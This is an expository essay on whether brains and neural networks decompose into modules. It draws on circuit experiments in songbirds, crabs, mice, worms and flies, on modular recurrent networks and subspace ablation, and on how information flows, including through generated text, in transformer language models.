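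The length of an intervention matters too. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports using 200-millisecond light pulses to disturb the endings of Nif's neurons inside HVC. The pulses changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds but had no detectable effect on the song of four awake ones. Muscimol acts for much longer and silences Nif itself, so the two results need not conflict. The claim that song needs Nif is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much of Nif is lost and for how long.

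The rat experiments also don't show that motor cortex is unnecessary for skilled movement in general, because Kawai and colleagues deliberately chose a task that requires no dexterity. When Jian-Zhong Guo and colleagues (2015) briefly silenced the cortex of mice that had learned to reach for and grasp a food pellet, the mice failed to start the movement or froze in the middle of it. Grasping may need instructions from the cortex, but this was also a silencing experiment, so it can't rule out a permissive role.

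### A circuit of about thirty neurons

Some of these difficulties come from not knowing the circuit. Researchers know much more about the circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. The ganglion has 26 to 30 neurons depending on the species, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. The crab *Cancer borealis* has 26 or 27, which *When complex neuronal structures may not matter* divides into fourteen types. Researchers can recognise the same neurons in every animal, have mapped the connections between them, and can keep the ganglion working in a dish.

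The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth that grind food inside the stomach, repeats roughly every 5 to 15 seconds.

*Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* summarises a good modular explanation of the pyloric rhythm. One neuron called AB and two called PD form a pacemaker, and strong electrical connections make them burst together. During each burst they inhibit the LP and PY neurons. When the burst ends, LP fires first and PY follows, until the next burst silences them both. In this explanation, each part has a specific role, and the order of firing follows from the connections between the parts.

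Some neurons, however, take part in both rhythms. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* describes two types, IC and VD, that take part in the gastric mill rhythm while also firing in time with the pyloric rhythm. Another type, LPG, normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm because it is electrically connected to the pacemaker. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, researchers added a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that neurons use as a signal, and kept LP from firing. LPG then alternated between long, slow bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm and short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm.

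The researchers had to stop LP because the peptide excites it when applied alone. In the crab, the peptide comes from a neuron called MCN5, which also releases glutamate, and the glutamate inhibits LP. Bathing the ganglion in the peptide therefore has a different effect from activating MCN5. A researcher who tested only the peptide would have misjudged what the neuron does.

Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, can also have different effects depending on what the circuit is already doing. Michael Nusbaum and Eve Marder showed in 1989 that a neuron releasing the peptide proctolin speeds up a slow pyloric rhythm but has little effect on a fast one. The claim that proctolin speeds up the rhythm is thus true only for part of the range of starting speeds, so it does not meet Sternberg's requirement that an effect hold at every level of the other factor. The state of the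 whole animal may also matter, and *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* extends this research to hormones circulating in a crab's blood.

Even a complete wiring diagram and a list of modulators leave out the strengths of the connections, which differ between animals. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified pyloric circuit. About 450,000 produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different connection strengths. A researcher who averages measurements from many crabs may therefore describe a circuit that wouldn't work. Because many combinations of strengths work, the ganglion may also be better able to repair itself. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports that the pyloric network regains its rhythm after a long period without neuromodulators, much as HVC recovers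 without Nif.

Parker argues against reductionism in neuroscience by pointing out that even in simple nervous systems like this one, researchers have made errors and left gaps after decades of work. But they went wrong specifically when they assumed that each neuron belongs to one rhythm, or that a chemical has one effect. They have explained much of what the ganglion does by describing its neurons and connections under stated chemical conditions, which is close to what Burnston recommends. This is possible because the ganglion has only thirty neurons, each identifiable by name, and it is hard to see how researchers could test every relevant condition in a brain with millions.

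### Inhibition stabilisation in cortex

A common way to silence a patch of cortex is to excite its inhibitory neurons. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, 2019) found this more effective in mice than silencing neurons directly with light-driven pumps, though the effects spread beyond the targeted neurons. If the cortex is inhibition-stabilised, the inhibitory neurons that receive the extra drive may end up less active.

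Researchers had found clear evidence of this regime in the visual cortex of cats, but only while the cats viewed a stimulus. Several studies of mice found the ordinary response, in which stimulating inhibitory cells makes them more active. One study did find a drop in these cells' activity in the auditory cortex, but traced it to inhibitory cells in one layer suppressing those in another, which does not require unstable excitation.

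*Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks* reports recordings from the visual cortex of mice bred so that all their inhibitory neurons respond to light. The mice viewed a blank grey screen during the recordings. To tell which cells were inhibitory, the researchers later added drugs that block most communication between neurons. Cells that fired more under the light despite the drugs had to be responding to it directly, which identified 56 of the 167 recorded neurons as inhibitory. Before the drugs, with the circuit intact, 91% of these 56 neurons fired less when the light came on weakly.

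Inhibitory activity also followed the same sequence as in the two-population circuit, rising for a few milliseconds and falling below its starting level after 13 milliseconds. The researchers used the responses with and without drugs to estimate the strength of the excitatory population's connections to itself. Their median estimate was 4.7 and the most likely value 2.5, both well above the critical value of 1. They found the paradoxical drop in somatosensory and motor cortex too, though it was smaller in motor cortex.

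They also showed why earlier studies might have missed it. Many researchers stimulate only parvalbumin cells, the most numerous class of cortical inhibitory neuron, and use a virus to make them sensitive to light. With this method, the average activity of the stimulated cells no longer dropped significantly, and activity initially fell in only 22 of 42 cells. In mice bred to carry a light-sensitive protein instead, it initially fell in 24 of 27. The virus had reached about half as many cells, and a model in which light drives 60% of the inhibitory population reproduced the weaker effect. The two groups of mice carried different light-sensitive proteins, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled, but the result matches the calculation that stimulating only part of the inhibitory population can hide the drop.

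Two laboratories could therefore stimulate the same cell type in the same area and disagree about whether its activity rises or falls. *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* warns that box-and-arrow diagrams are of limited use in interpreting such experiments. The recordings are good evidence against independent modulation in unstimulated cortex. They are weaker evidence about where the stabilising loop runs, because connections with other regions could contribute to it.

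### Measured influence and wiring in a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is well suited to testing how well the wiring between neurons predicts their influence on one another, because researchers have mapped its nervous system neuron by neuron. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured this influence directly. They used light to activate one neuron at a time, usually for half a second or less, and a microscope to record calcium levels, which rise with activity, in the other neurons of the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

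Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Directly wired pairs were more likely to pass than distant ones, but many directly wired pairs reliably showed no response, and some pairs with almost no wiring between them showed strong responses.

The measurements reflect the effective coupling over every route, so comparing them directly with the wiring would be unfair. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts to set the connection strengths and gene activity to guess which connections are inhibitory. The simulation predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measurements improved the predictions, but they remained poor.

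Part of the explanation is that some signals do not travel through the wiring. Neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. These worms had fewer functional connections, and their responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring. In normal worms, activating the neuron RID caused strong responses in three types of neuron it does not connect to directly. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons ran through single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses were weak or absent. A screen of all the measured pairs of neurons found 53 that may communicate only through neuropeptides.

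The measured influences in the atlas predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did.

The failed simulation counts more against a particular list of parts and connections than against decomposability. Better descriptions of the same neurons might make the predictions accurate, and Randi and colleagues acknowledge that wrong assumptions about timing or nonlinearity would also have made them worse. Their worms were immobilised, and came from a strain that moves less than normal worms even when free. They stimulated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas can't show how two influences combine. Drifting peptides may matter less in a large brain, because they have further to travel.

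### A brain-wide map of a decision

Recording without intervening lets researchers cover much more of the brain at once. The largest such effort in mice is by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which twelve laboratories trained animals on the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice. The 699 probes passed through 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units, some of them mixtures of several cells. The main analyses use 62,857 well-isolated neurons from 201 regions.

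On each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one triggered a burst of noise and a short wait. The patch varied in contrast and was sometimes invisible. It appeared more often on one side for several dozen trials in a row, so a mouse could do better than chance on invisible trials by remembering which side had recently been more common. The mice chose correctly on 81% of all trials and on 59% of those with an invisible patch.

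| Signal | When researchers looked for it | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the stimulus | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, and at most about 10% in any region |
| Choice of left or right | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons, most often in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | Nearly every region |
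| Speed of the wheel | From 200 ms before movement to 1 s after it began | 163 of 201 regions |

The percentages for stimulus and choice come from an analysis that compared trials differing in only one respect. This analysis is stricter than decoding, in which researchers train a simple statistical model to predict something, such as the animal's choice, from neural activity. Researchers could find both signals in more places by decoding.

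The stimulus signal comes closest to the modular picture. It reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, followed by other visual areas. It reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 milliseconds or more. The choice signal spread in a much less orderly way, appearing at nearly the same time in parts of the thalamus and cortex and then in many other places, including some that neuroscientists had associated with simple motor control.

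The reward signal may be less widespread than it appears. Mice lick when they receive water, and activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second in step with the licking. Meshulam and colleagues therefore think that movement accounts for much of the apparent reward signal. They also found that the task explains only a small part of most neurons' activity.

### Why decoding does not show need

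Meshulam and colleagues found that information about the choice is widespread. They conclude that their data rule out the idea that only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour, but recordings alone cannot support that conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the different systems make specific contributions, and they cite studies in which silencing regions that carried decision signals had little effect on behaviour.

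Suppose one region makes the choice and sends a copy to nine others, which use it to adjust posture or prepare for the sound of the reward. A decoder could read the choice from all ten regions, but silencing the nine would leave the choice unchanged. Such copies are useful because an animal needs to distinguish its own movements from movements around it.

Decoding can also confuse variables that are correlated, such as the stimulus and the animal's choice. If a mouse turns the wheel in the correct direction on 81% of trials, a decoder could identify the side of the stimulus 81% of the time from a region that carries only the choice, even if no visual signal ever reaches that region. The stricter analysis of single neurons is meant to catch this error, though it can miss weak signals that many neurons share.

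Researchers can just as easily make the reverse mistake and conclude that a region isn't needed because nothing can be decoded from it. In the chain of neurons above, Nif's 4 units behave the same way whatever the bird sings, so nothing about the song could be decoded from them, yet the chain stops without them. To test whether a region is needed, researchers have to intervene, and then they again face all the problems of silencing and lesions.

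The map does count against strictly one-directional flow. When two regions were recorded together, the past activity of each usually helped predict the other's later activity, as expected with recurrent connectivity. But this kind of analysis also found a false link in the microprocessor, and a third region driving both could produce the same result.

### Where the evidence for locality is strong

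The case for specialised areas is strongest when recording, damage and stimulation agree. Neurons in area MT respond to particular directions of motion. In 1988 William Newsome and Edmond Paré damaged MT in monkeys and found that the animals needed a much stronger motion signal to judge its direction, while their ability to see faint stationary patterns hardly changed. Two years later, Newsome and other colleagues stimulated small groups of MT cells that preferred one direction, and the monkeys reported that direction more often. A general disturbance spreading from MT could hardly explain why stimulation shifted the monkeys' answers in the direction expected from the recordings, though it might explain the effect of the damage.

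Human patients provide similar evidence, though from fewer cases. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman who had lost most of her perception of motion after damage to both sides of the brain. She found it hard to pour tea because the liquid looked frozen, but she could still see colour and shape. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites in the brain of a patient who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Faces looked distorted to him during the stimulation, while other objects changed far less.

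These results support locality in the sense that most of the brain does not do the job. They don't show that an area has only one job, and MT's role in judging depth suggests that it may have several. They also don't explain how the area does its work.

The explanation of the fruit fly's heading system goes further, covering both where the function is and how a recurrent circuit performs it. A few dozen "compass" neurons form a ring in the centre of the fly's brain. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) imaged them while a tethered fly walked on a ball, surrounded by a simple virtual scene. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved around the ring as the fly turned. In darkness the patch still followed the fly's turns, though errors built up, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still.

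Theorists had long before proposed a circuit with these properties for heading cells in rats. In this circuit, called a ring attractor, neighbouring neurons excite one another, which keeps a patch of activity going without outside input. Each active patch also inhibits the rest of the ring, so only one can last. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) tested this by using light to create a second patch elsewhere in the fly's ring. The original patch disappeared. The new one persisted after the light went off, and it moved normally when the fly turned.

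Two other sets of neurons move the patch. Each neuron takes input from one position on the ring and sends output to a neighbouring one, clockwise in one set and anticlockwise in the other. A turn makes one set more active than the other, which moves the patch around the ring. Jonathan Green and colleagues (2017) stimulated these neurons, and the patch shifted as expected from the wiring. When they blocked the neurons' output, the compass no longer tracked turns properly in the dark.

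This explanation relies heavily on decomposition, even though information flows in loops and no single neuron could store the heading. Positions within the circuit can't be modulated independently, because raising activity at one lowers it at the others. The compass as a whole is more separable from the rest of the fly's behaviour. Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues (2018) silenced the compass neurons in flies that were steering by an artificial sun. The flies could no longer hold a course at an arbitrary angle to the sun, but they could still fly and steer straight towards it.

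The fly's compass has limits as a model for other circuits. Randi and colleagues mention it as a case where connections change with experience, so a wiring diagram alone does not show how a given fly has matched the ring to its surroundings. The moving patch was also easy to recognise, because the neurons sit in the same order as the headings they represent. Heading cells in mammals do not lie in a ring, so Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) had to look for the ring in the joint activity of many cells in mice. They found it both when the mice were awake and during REM sleep.

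## Controlled experiments on small recurrent networks

Researchers can read every connection strength in a trained recurrent network, change one and rerun the same trial, which nobody can do in a living animal, even for the fly's compass. These networks are a useful middle case between brain circuits and language models. Like brain circuits, they contain loops, respond nonlinearly and acquire their connections by learning. Language models give researchers the same access, but most have no loops within a single prediction. Looped models, which reuse the same layers, are an exception.

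A typical network has a few hundred units or fewer, which all update together in small time steps:

h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α f(W h(t) + V u(t) + b).

Here h lists the activities of the units, u is the input, W holds the connections among the units, V holds the connections from the input, and b is a constant for each unit. With α = 0.2, each unit keeps 80% of its previous activity and takes the other 20% from f, the activation function. f is commonly either softplus, a smoothed threshold that never gives a negative number, or tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The choice affects whether single units specialise.

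### Clusters and shared motifs

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained single networks to perform 20 tasks like those that neuroscientists give to monkeys. To see whether units specialised, they compared how much each unit's activity varied during two tasks, A and B:

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B).

A unit scores 1 if its activity varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. In some networks the units formed clusters, and ablating a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. Networks with tanh units had no clear clusters. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found the same difference in networks they trained on 11 tasks (*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*). For one pair of tasks, 74% of softplus units scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% of tanh units.

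Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2024) found that such networks reuse "dynamical motifs", patterns of activity that carry out one step of several tasks. For example, different tasks that required memory of a direction used the same ring attractor, the kind of circuit that tracks heading in the fly. In networks whose units could not have negative activity, particular clusters of units carried out these motifs. The function of a cluster may therefore be a step that many tasks share. Ablating the ring attractor to remove one memory task would also damage the others that use it.

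### When wiring produces specialisation

Those networks developed their clusters during training. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, instead built two modules into a recurrent network and tested whether each would take on its own function. Each module received an image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the two had the same parity. The modules could divide the work, because each needed only to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

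The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network could use. They measured structural modularity with Q, a standard quantity in network science that compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. For two equal modules with every internal connection present,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when p = 1 and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as p approaches 0. To measure specialisation, they tested which digit a new classifier could identify from each module's activity. They also trained a classifier on both modules and silenced one of them, and they checked how far each module's activity depended on each digit. All three measures gave the same result. Modules with Q above 0.4, a level that network scientists would consider very modular, specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose steeply only as Q came close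 to 0.5.

The result is less surprising when the connections are counted. Each module had 25 neurons, so there were 625 possible connections in each direction. A Q of 0.4 leaves about 69 of them, which can carry far more than the one bit the task requires, while a single connection in each direction gives a Q of 0.498. The modules therefore become isolated mostly within a narrow range at the top of the scale. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which still allows about 100 connections each way. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure. Their warning to neuroscientists is still sound, because Q is widely used on maps of brain wiring, and modules in a network with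 a high Q do not necessarily do different things.

The modules also specialised less when the two digits tended to be the same, since recognising one digit then revealed a lot about the other. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules. When both modules received both digits, it depended mainly on module size, and the modules divided the work only if a single one was too small to recognise both digits. In general, specialisation increased when neurons or connections were scarce, so a network with plenty of both is less likely to divide a task the way a researcher would.

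Some networks also divided the work in a way that the measures did not detect. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident output, one module often produced all the answers and the other supplied it with information. The answering module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised even though the two modules had different roles.

Specialisation also changed within a single trial. With a constant image and many connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, which gave the modules something new to exchange at every step, it kept falling. In another version, the digits appeared at random times. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to represent it. Once the second appeared, each module shifted to representing its own digit, and then specialisation declined again.

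Two researchers who measured such a network a few steps apart could therefore disagree about whether a module was specialised. The connections stayed the same throughout, so the change was in the information each module held, as in the multiplying unit whose output depends on a second signal. The measures also show more about what information a module holds than about whether the network needs it. Even the silencing test used a newly trained classifier to name the digits, instead of checking the network's own answers.

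### Modular in structure but not in function

Very sparse connections between modules can also have the opposite effect. In *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021) recorded from monkeys that saw two patterns of moving dots, one after the other, and judged whether the patterns belonged to the same learned category. They then trained networks with two modules on the same task. One module represented a parietal area and received the motion signals, and the other represented the prefrontal cortex and produced the decision.

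When Zhou and colleagues restricted too tightly which units could communicate across modules, some networks solved the task inside one module. The researchers describe these networks as "modular in structure but not in function". All the motion signals entered through one module, which could do the whole comparison and pass on the answer. Béna and Goodman found more specialisation with fewer connections, but in their main experiment each module received a different digit, so neither could solve the task alone. Whether isolation produces a division of labour thus depends on whether the task requires both modules.

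The researchers eventually chose a simpler rule because it consistently produced modules with different patterns of activity. Under this rule, there were fewer connections between modules than within them, and inhibition occurred only within modules. Of 50 networks trained this way, 41 learned the task. As in the monkeys, the parietal module carried more information about the categories, and the prefrontal module carried more about whether the categories matched. This resemblance would be stronger evidence if the researchers had fixed the design before seeing how the modules behaved.

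The trained networks also differed in how much they relied on feedback. Reducing the signals from the prefrontal module back to the parietal module changed the parietal module's information about the match in 17 of the 41 networks. All 41 had the same design and learned the same task almost perfectly, but they began training with different random weights. One-directional flow can therefore be a reasonable approximation for one trained network and wrong for another that behaves the same way.

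Within the prefrontal module, some units responded to particular combinations of the two categories, while others came closer to adding the two signals. Silencing the half that combined the signals most nonlinearly hurt performance more than silencing the other half, although both halves were equally active. The more nonlinear half also had stronger connections to the parietal module, to each other and to the outputs that reported the decision. The network could therefore be usefully divided within the prefrontal module as well as at the built-in boundary between modules.

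### Drawing boundaries from activity

Researchers can also look for modules in a trained network without building them in. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) grouped units whose activities rose and fell together, placing each unit in exactly one group. They then asked whether the boundaries between groups affected what the network did.

In their main task, the network had to decide which of two fluctuating signals was larger on average. The method found four groups. One became more active as evidence for signal 1 grew, and another as evidence for signal 2 grew. When the researchers cut the first group's connections to the output units, accuracy fell almost to zero on trials where signal 1 was the right answer and stayed high on the others. Cutting the second group's connections had the opposite effect.

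The experiment shows that the boundary between the two groups matters to the output, but not that the network has two separate functions. The result resembles a double dissociation, but accuracy was near zero, much worse than guessing, because the damaged network could no longer produce one answer and produced the other instead. The two groups may also be two halves of a single comparison, since one became less active as the other became more active.

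In a second experiment, the researchers left the outputs alone. They gave the network a strong, constant input in favour of one signal, cut connections within one group, and measured how far the network's activity lay from the boundary between its two decisions. Across 100 trained networks, damage to one group mainly weakened the response to signal 1, and damage to the other mainly weakened the response to signal 2. This is better evidence that the groups have different functions. However, the researchers had defined the groups here by the weights of their input connections, so we should expect some of the difference.

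The same units also formed different groups in different tasks. Tanner and colleagues trained one network on two tasks and could tell from the grouping alone which task it was performing. A list of a group's members made during one task could therefore be wrong for another. The researchers suggest that whether such activity is modular may not be a well-posed question, because a network can behave modularly in some cases and not in others.

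### Neurons and subspaces

Every method so far assigns whole neurons to modules. This fails in the earlier example of four neurons that share two features, even though a researcher can remove one feature and keep the other. Saha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of modularity. A network has neuron-level modularity if different functions use different neurons. It has subspace-level modularity if different functions use separable sets of directions in its activity, even if every neuron contributes to every function.

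To test for each kind, they multiply the activity h by a matrix Q (unrelated to the Q that measures wiring) and divide the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The first block is meant for function A and the second for function B, and the residual block holds everything else. They allow Q three degrees of freedom:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each neuron still goes into one block.
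- An orthogonal map can also rotate the activity, which mixes neurons but keeps all lengths and angles the same.
- An invertible map can also stretch and skew the activity, as long as it loses no information.

Suppose feature A raises neuron 1 by a, and feature B raises both neurons by b. Neuron 1 then holds a + b, and neuron 2 holds b. No permutation separates the features, because neuron 1 contains both. A rotation can make one new coordinate depend only on A or only on B, but the other coordinate must be at right angles to it and still mixes the two. An invertible map can separate them by using neuron 1 minus neuron 2 as one coordinate and neuron 2 as the other, which gives a and b. However, an invertible map cannot undo superposition.

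For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two simple readouts, one to answer task A from z_A and the other to answer task B from z_B. They then run the network on new trials. At every time step, they apply Q, set one block to zero, convert the activity back with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue. This subspace ablation tests the network's own performance.

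They summarise the results with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

S₁ and S₂ are the intended accuracy losses on the two tasks, and C₁ and C₂ are the unintended losses. The index is positive only if the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger unintended loss.

An experiment based on a 2013 study by Valerio Mante and colleagues shows how this works. Ten tanh networks received evidence about both motion and colour, along with a signal that told them which to report. After training an invertible map for each network, the researchers measured these average accuracies:

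| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace ablated | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace ablated | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual ablated | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in this task, so even reducing each function to guesswork with no side effects would give an index of only about 0.37. Indices from tasks with different chance levels are not directly comparable.

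In the same networks, directions that predicted the evidence well were not necessary for accuracy. The researchers found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each explained about three-quarters of the variation in its evidence, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The selective losses appeared only when the researchers removed subspaces with more dimensions, and the index levelled off at 15 to 20 dimensions out of 256.

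Their main result concerns the two tasks on which softplus and tanh units had differed. In the Anti task, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it reports the stronger of two stimuli.

| Method | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus network's functions can be separated at every level. In the tanh network, ranking the neurons reveals no double dissociation, and a learned permutation reaches only 0.08, but a rotation reveals one and an invertible map reveals a stronger one. This result supports Driscoll and colleagues' suspicion that such networks contain functional structure that does not line up with single units. It also weakens a common argument against modularity, because functions can be separable even when individual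 neurons respond to several things.

### How far the result reaches

Saha and colleagues chose the two functions in advance, trained the map to separate them, and saved the version from training that caused the largest selective losses. A flexible enough map might therefore separate any two things, so they ran two controls in the motion and colour networks. The average index was 0.261 when the map was trained on the true answers, 0.010 when they shuffled the correct answers before training the map, and 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the learned ones. These controls make it unlikely that the method produces separations where none exist.

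The controls don't show that the network divides into these two functions rather than others. In the two-neuron example, the coordinate for A was neuron 1 minus neuron 2 because B affected both neurons. If the researcher had compared A with a feature C that raises only neuron 2, the coordinate for A would have been neuron 1 alone. The subspace for A can therefore depend on the function A is compared with. The researchers leave open whether the method extends to more than two functions at once. By contrast, sparse autoencoders look for many features without anyone naming them beforehand.

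The invertible map's advantage over the rotation in the table is also weak evidence about how the network is organised, because the invertible map starts from the trained rotation and only adds flexibility. The motion and colour networks are better evidence that this flexibility sometimes matters, because rotations there gave an index near zero whatever the size of the subspaces.

The main limitation is the choice of tasks. Anti and DM1 have no computation in common, so they are the easiest kind of pair to separate. An appendix also compares DM1 with two variants, one that adds a delay between the stimuli and one that has distracting stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings for the invertible map, the index was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

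Saha and colleagues reasonably present these failures as further evidence that their method doesn't find modules where none exist. But the failures also show that the main result is of little use to someone who wants to remove one skill and keep a similar one. Driscoll and colleagues found that two tasks can use the same motif, in which case there may be no separate subspaces to find. So softplus networks separate tasks "at every level" only when the tasks are unrelated.

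The residual raises a similar problem. In the motion and colour networks, removing it lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 percentage points. The two functions could be separated from each other, but both still needed some of the same activity in the rest of the network.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied their maps to trained vision and language models, which are not recurrent. For vision, they rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 painting styles and trained one subspace to group images with the same content and another to group images with the same style. They tested the maps on 10,000 new images, made from 100 scenes and 100 styles, by finding each image's nearest neighbors in each subspace.

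In Swin-Base, an image transformer, a permutation barely separated style from content. An image's neighbours in the style subspace were only 1.1 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. A rotation raised this ratio to 7.2, and an invertible map raised it to 16.1. For shared content, the ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other vision models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family even invertible maps separated style poorly. Random labels produced ratios close to 1. The method also failed, as it should, to separate a digit image's exact content from the digit's identity, because the content determines the identity.

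For language, the researchers tried to separate meaning from grammar. They tested the maps on 627 sentences, with paraphrases of each and sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words. Their score for grammar is

(matches found in the grammar subspace − matches found in the meaning subspace) / (matches found in the grammar subspace),

and the score for meaning is the equivalent with the subspaces reversed. When they looked only at the closest sentence in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, both scores were 0.00 for a permutation. An invertible map scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

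The paper's abstract describes both pairs as dissociating under ablation, but the experiments with vision and language models did not measure how removing anything affected behaviour. They sorted the models' internal representations and checked which images or sentences ended up near one another. This shows that the information is available in different subspaces, but the motion and colour networks illustrate that a network may not need a direction even if a researcher can read information from it. The researchers name behavioural tests as a natural next step, such as checking whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but not judgements of texture.

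Finally, they used the subspaces to predict brain scans. The style subspace predicted activity in early visual areas better, while the content subspace did better in later areas involved in recognising objects. In language areas, the meaning subspace predicted activity better than the grammar subspace did. Earlier scans had shown no reliable separation between grammar and word meaning in individual voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. Subspaces may explain this, because two functions could share every voxel and still be separable in the pattern of activity across voxels. However, the original, undivided sentence representations predicted activity in the language areas better than either subspace did.

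## Loops and the direction of information flow in language models

An ordinary language model has no loops within a single prediction, but generating text creates one because each word the model produces becomes part of its input. Looped models add another loop by reusing their layers before producing each word.

### Upward and forward

We can picture a transformer's activity as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The model computes each cell using only cells from the row below, in the same column or columns to the left. Information therefore moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. Within one pass, layer 20 at the fifth token can affect layer 21 at the ninth token, but it can't affect layer 10 there, and nothing at the ninth token can affect the fifth.

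This order lets researchers trace an answer back to its origins. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) describes a method that starts with the attention heads that write the answer, identifies the token each head copied from, and then looks in lower layers for the heads that put the information there. The search has to end because every step leads to a lower layer, whereas in a brain it could return to the area where it began.

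One-way flow also limits what a model can do. To name the capital of the country where a composer was born, a model must first identify the country. If it does this only in a high layer, the lower layers that could have supplied the capital have already run, and the model may fail to answer correctly. Eden Biran and colleagues studied such failures in a 2024 experiment, cited in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026). Copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of them.

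### Written text as a loop

When a model generates text, it turns the top layer's output into a probability for each possible next token, picks one token and feeds it back in at the bottom. That token is the only thing that passes from high layers to low ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as using this route. For example, a model that identifies a country in layer 30 can write down its name, and layer 1 can then start working out its capital.

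Because of this loop, a test for one-directional flow can give two different results. Suppose a researcher ablates a head in layer 20 and records layer 3. If she supplies the text, layer 3 doesn't change at any token. If the model writes the text, the ablation may change one word, and layer 3 may then respond differently at every later token. Both results are correct, but only the first isolates what layer 20 does within a pass. An explanation of a long answer therefore has to include the loop, though an explanation of a single prediction can omit it.

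This loop is easier to study than most because researchers can read all the text that passes down and replace any of it. But the text is not a full record of the model's reasoning. Attention lets each new token draw on the internal states of earlier ones, so a result can reach later tokens without appearing in the text, as long as only layers above the one that computed it need it.

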